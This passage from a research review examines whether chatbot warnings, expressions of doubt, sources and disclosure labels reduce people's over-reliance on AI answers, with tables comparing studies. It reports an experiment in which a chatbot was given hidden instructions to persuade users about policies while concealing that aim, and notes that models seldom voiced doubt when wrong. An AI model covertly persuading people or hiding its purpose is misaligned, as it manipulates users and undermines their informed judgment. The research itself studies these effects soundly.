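The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from only about 25 responses, and small differences between phrases mean little. But the gap between "not sure" and "sure" is far too large to be chance. People notice when a chatbot expresses doubt about a particular answer.

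That helps only if the chatbot expresses doubt in the right places. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and flags 60 of its 100 wrong answers and 90 of its right ones. If the flag is "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and every other answer begins "I am sure it's", people who reacted like those in this study would look up about 144 of the 150 flagged answers and 136 of the 850 others. They would be checking roughly where they should. But the models in Kelly and colleagues' test seldom expressed doubt when they were wrong.

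Whether a chatbot expresses doubt in the first person may matter too. In 2024, Kim and colleagues compared first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") with impersonal doubt in an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that phrases such as "I'm not sure" reduce over-reliance on unreliable answers.

Other specific cues give readers something to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers that came with sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes checking easier, while an explanation may only make an answer feel complete. Sources can also raise trust in people who never open them, so this benefit probably depends on the task being one where people check.

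The review also describes research in which learning where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. A notice for Maya might say that the chatbot often misses exceptions that depend on documents it hasn't seen. Explicit statements that the system has no data on a question are also promising. They have changed people's behaviour in research, but Blanchard and colleagues doubt that a company's chatbot would volunteer them.

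Even experts who know about AI's faults in general can still be misled by them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained deliberate errors for only one of the two groups. About 70% consulted it, and the group with the flawed suggestions did worse. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

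### Disclosing identity and purpose

Other warnings tell people that they are talking to an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. In the last week of July, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether knowing it makes people harder to persuade.

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot ran on a current OpenAI model and had hidden instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that aim. A control group saw no disclosure. A second group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI, first on a card before the chat and then in a banner during it. A third group saw the same label and a card that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order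 to conceal its aim. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| The speaker is an AI | 13.1 points |
| The speaker is an AI, with its aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no important effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. In the second group, 97.8% of people remembered the label, but it gave them almost no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. In the control group, which saw no label, 29.5% of people still remembered one.

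The card with the instructions gave people information they didn't have, and it halved the chatbot's influence. People who saw the card found the conversation more manipulative and thought of more counterarguments, but they were not significantly angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign behind the chatbot and supported stronger penalties for it.

In the investment experiment, by contrast, a chatbot was just as influential when people knew that it belonged to a bank with an interest in their choice. One difference is that a bank's interest is a reason to suspect slanted advice, while the quoted instructions showed people exactly what the chatbot was meant to do and that it would hide this from them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment can't show which of these mattered.

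The study also didn't measure whether people became better at judging arguments. A chatbot may persuade with true facts, and a reader who resists it because of its motives may end up further from the truth, so halving persuasion doesn't necessarily halve error. Disclosure also depends on the company that runs the chatbot describing its instructions honestly.

People may also condemn a chatbot without becoming any harder to influence. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a persuasive chatbot that adapted to people's physiological signals without their knowledge. After the researchers revealed this, people's evaluations of the chatbot changed sharply, but their attitudes kept moving in the same direction. The revelation always came halfway through the session, so the changed evaluations may partly reflect the order of events.

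A label can matter more when people don't already know that they are reading AI output. Long, Oyewole and colleagues told some of their 1,500 participants in advance that AI had helped to create a public health message. These participants found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information. Telling people only afterwards damaged their trust in the source instead. An honest label can therefore reduce how much readers learn from a good message, an effect that experiments measuring only trust would not detect.

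These results fit the earlier point that a warning matters only if readers learn something from it. People usually don't know what instructions a chatbot is following, which of its answers are doubtful, or what its answers fail to take into account.

### Benefits and costs compared

| Intervention | Effect on over-reliance | Cost in good advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" notice (Kıyak and colleagues) | No detectable change in following advice | Not measurable, because every case fitted both diagnoses |
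| Reminder to check, in a tutor's replies (Bo, Kumar and colleagues) | Possibly lower; students lost fewer marks | Unknown, because most of the advice was poor |
| Reminder to verify and adapt the advice (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | Lower on logic questions, no reliable change on most measures for estimates | None found |
| Highlighting uncertain words (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | Lower on logic questions | Probably some in both tasks |
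| Leaving the answer implicit (Bo, Wan and Anderson) | Lower in both tasks | Large on estimates, and extra time |
| "I'm not sure" before an answer (*Relying on the Unreliable*) | Much lower when the phrase accompanies a wrong answer | Large when it accompanies a right one, unless people can look it up |
| Advance warning about AI as a source (Spearing and colleagues) | No significant change | Not known, but people became more sceptical of AI in general |
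| Label saying that a chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Persuasion unchanged | None apparent |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Persuasion halved | Unknown, because the study didn't separate good arguments from bad |

When Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them immediately whether they were right, people followed far fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers and slightly more of its right ones. No warning in the table has worked as well, though the tasks were different.

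The evidence is weakest for the most common warning, the general notice. Researchers have often measured what people think of an answer shown with one, but much less often what people do with the answer. The medical trial is small, and its participants were unusually reluctant to follow AI. None of the experiments that found a benefit lasted long enough to show whether a disclaimer still works after months of use. Blanchard and colleagues also found few direct studies of people using a company's chatbot for a real purpose, and none that tested whether a warning works better for some subjects than others.

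Evidence from 2026 with current models is also scarce. The choice of model matters less when researchers write the answers themselves, because a planted error is equally wrong whichever model supposedly wrote it. But users have now had two more years of mostly good answers, so they may take a warning less seriously than participants did in 2024, or they may know better where chatbots go wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used a recent model and recent participants, but they studied persuasion about policy rather than factual mistakes.

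None of these experiments reproduces Maya's situation, in which the user has a document that the chatbot hasn't seen. To test this directly, researchers could give people a lease and an email from a landlord, let them ask a chatbot about the deposit, and vary only the warning. Some people would see the usual notice, and others would see "unless your landlord has agreed otherwise in writing" in the answer itself. The researchers could then count how many people in each group went back to the email.
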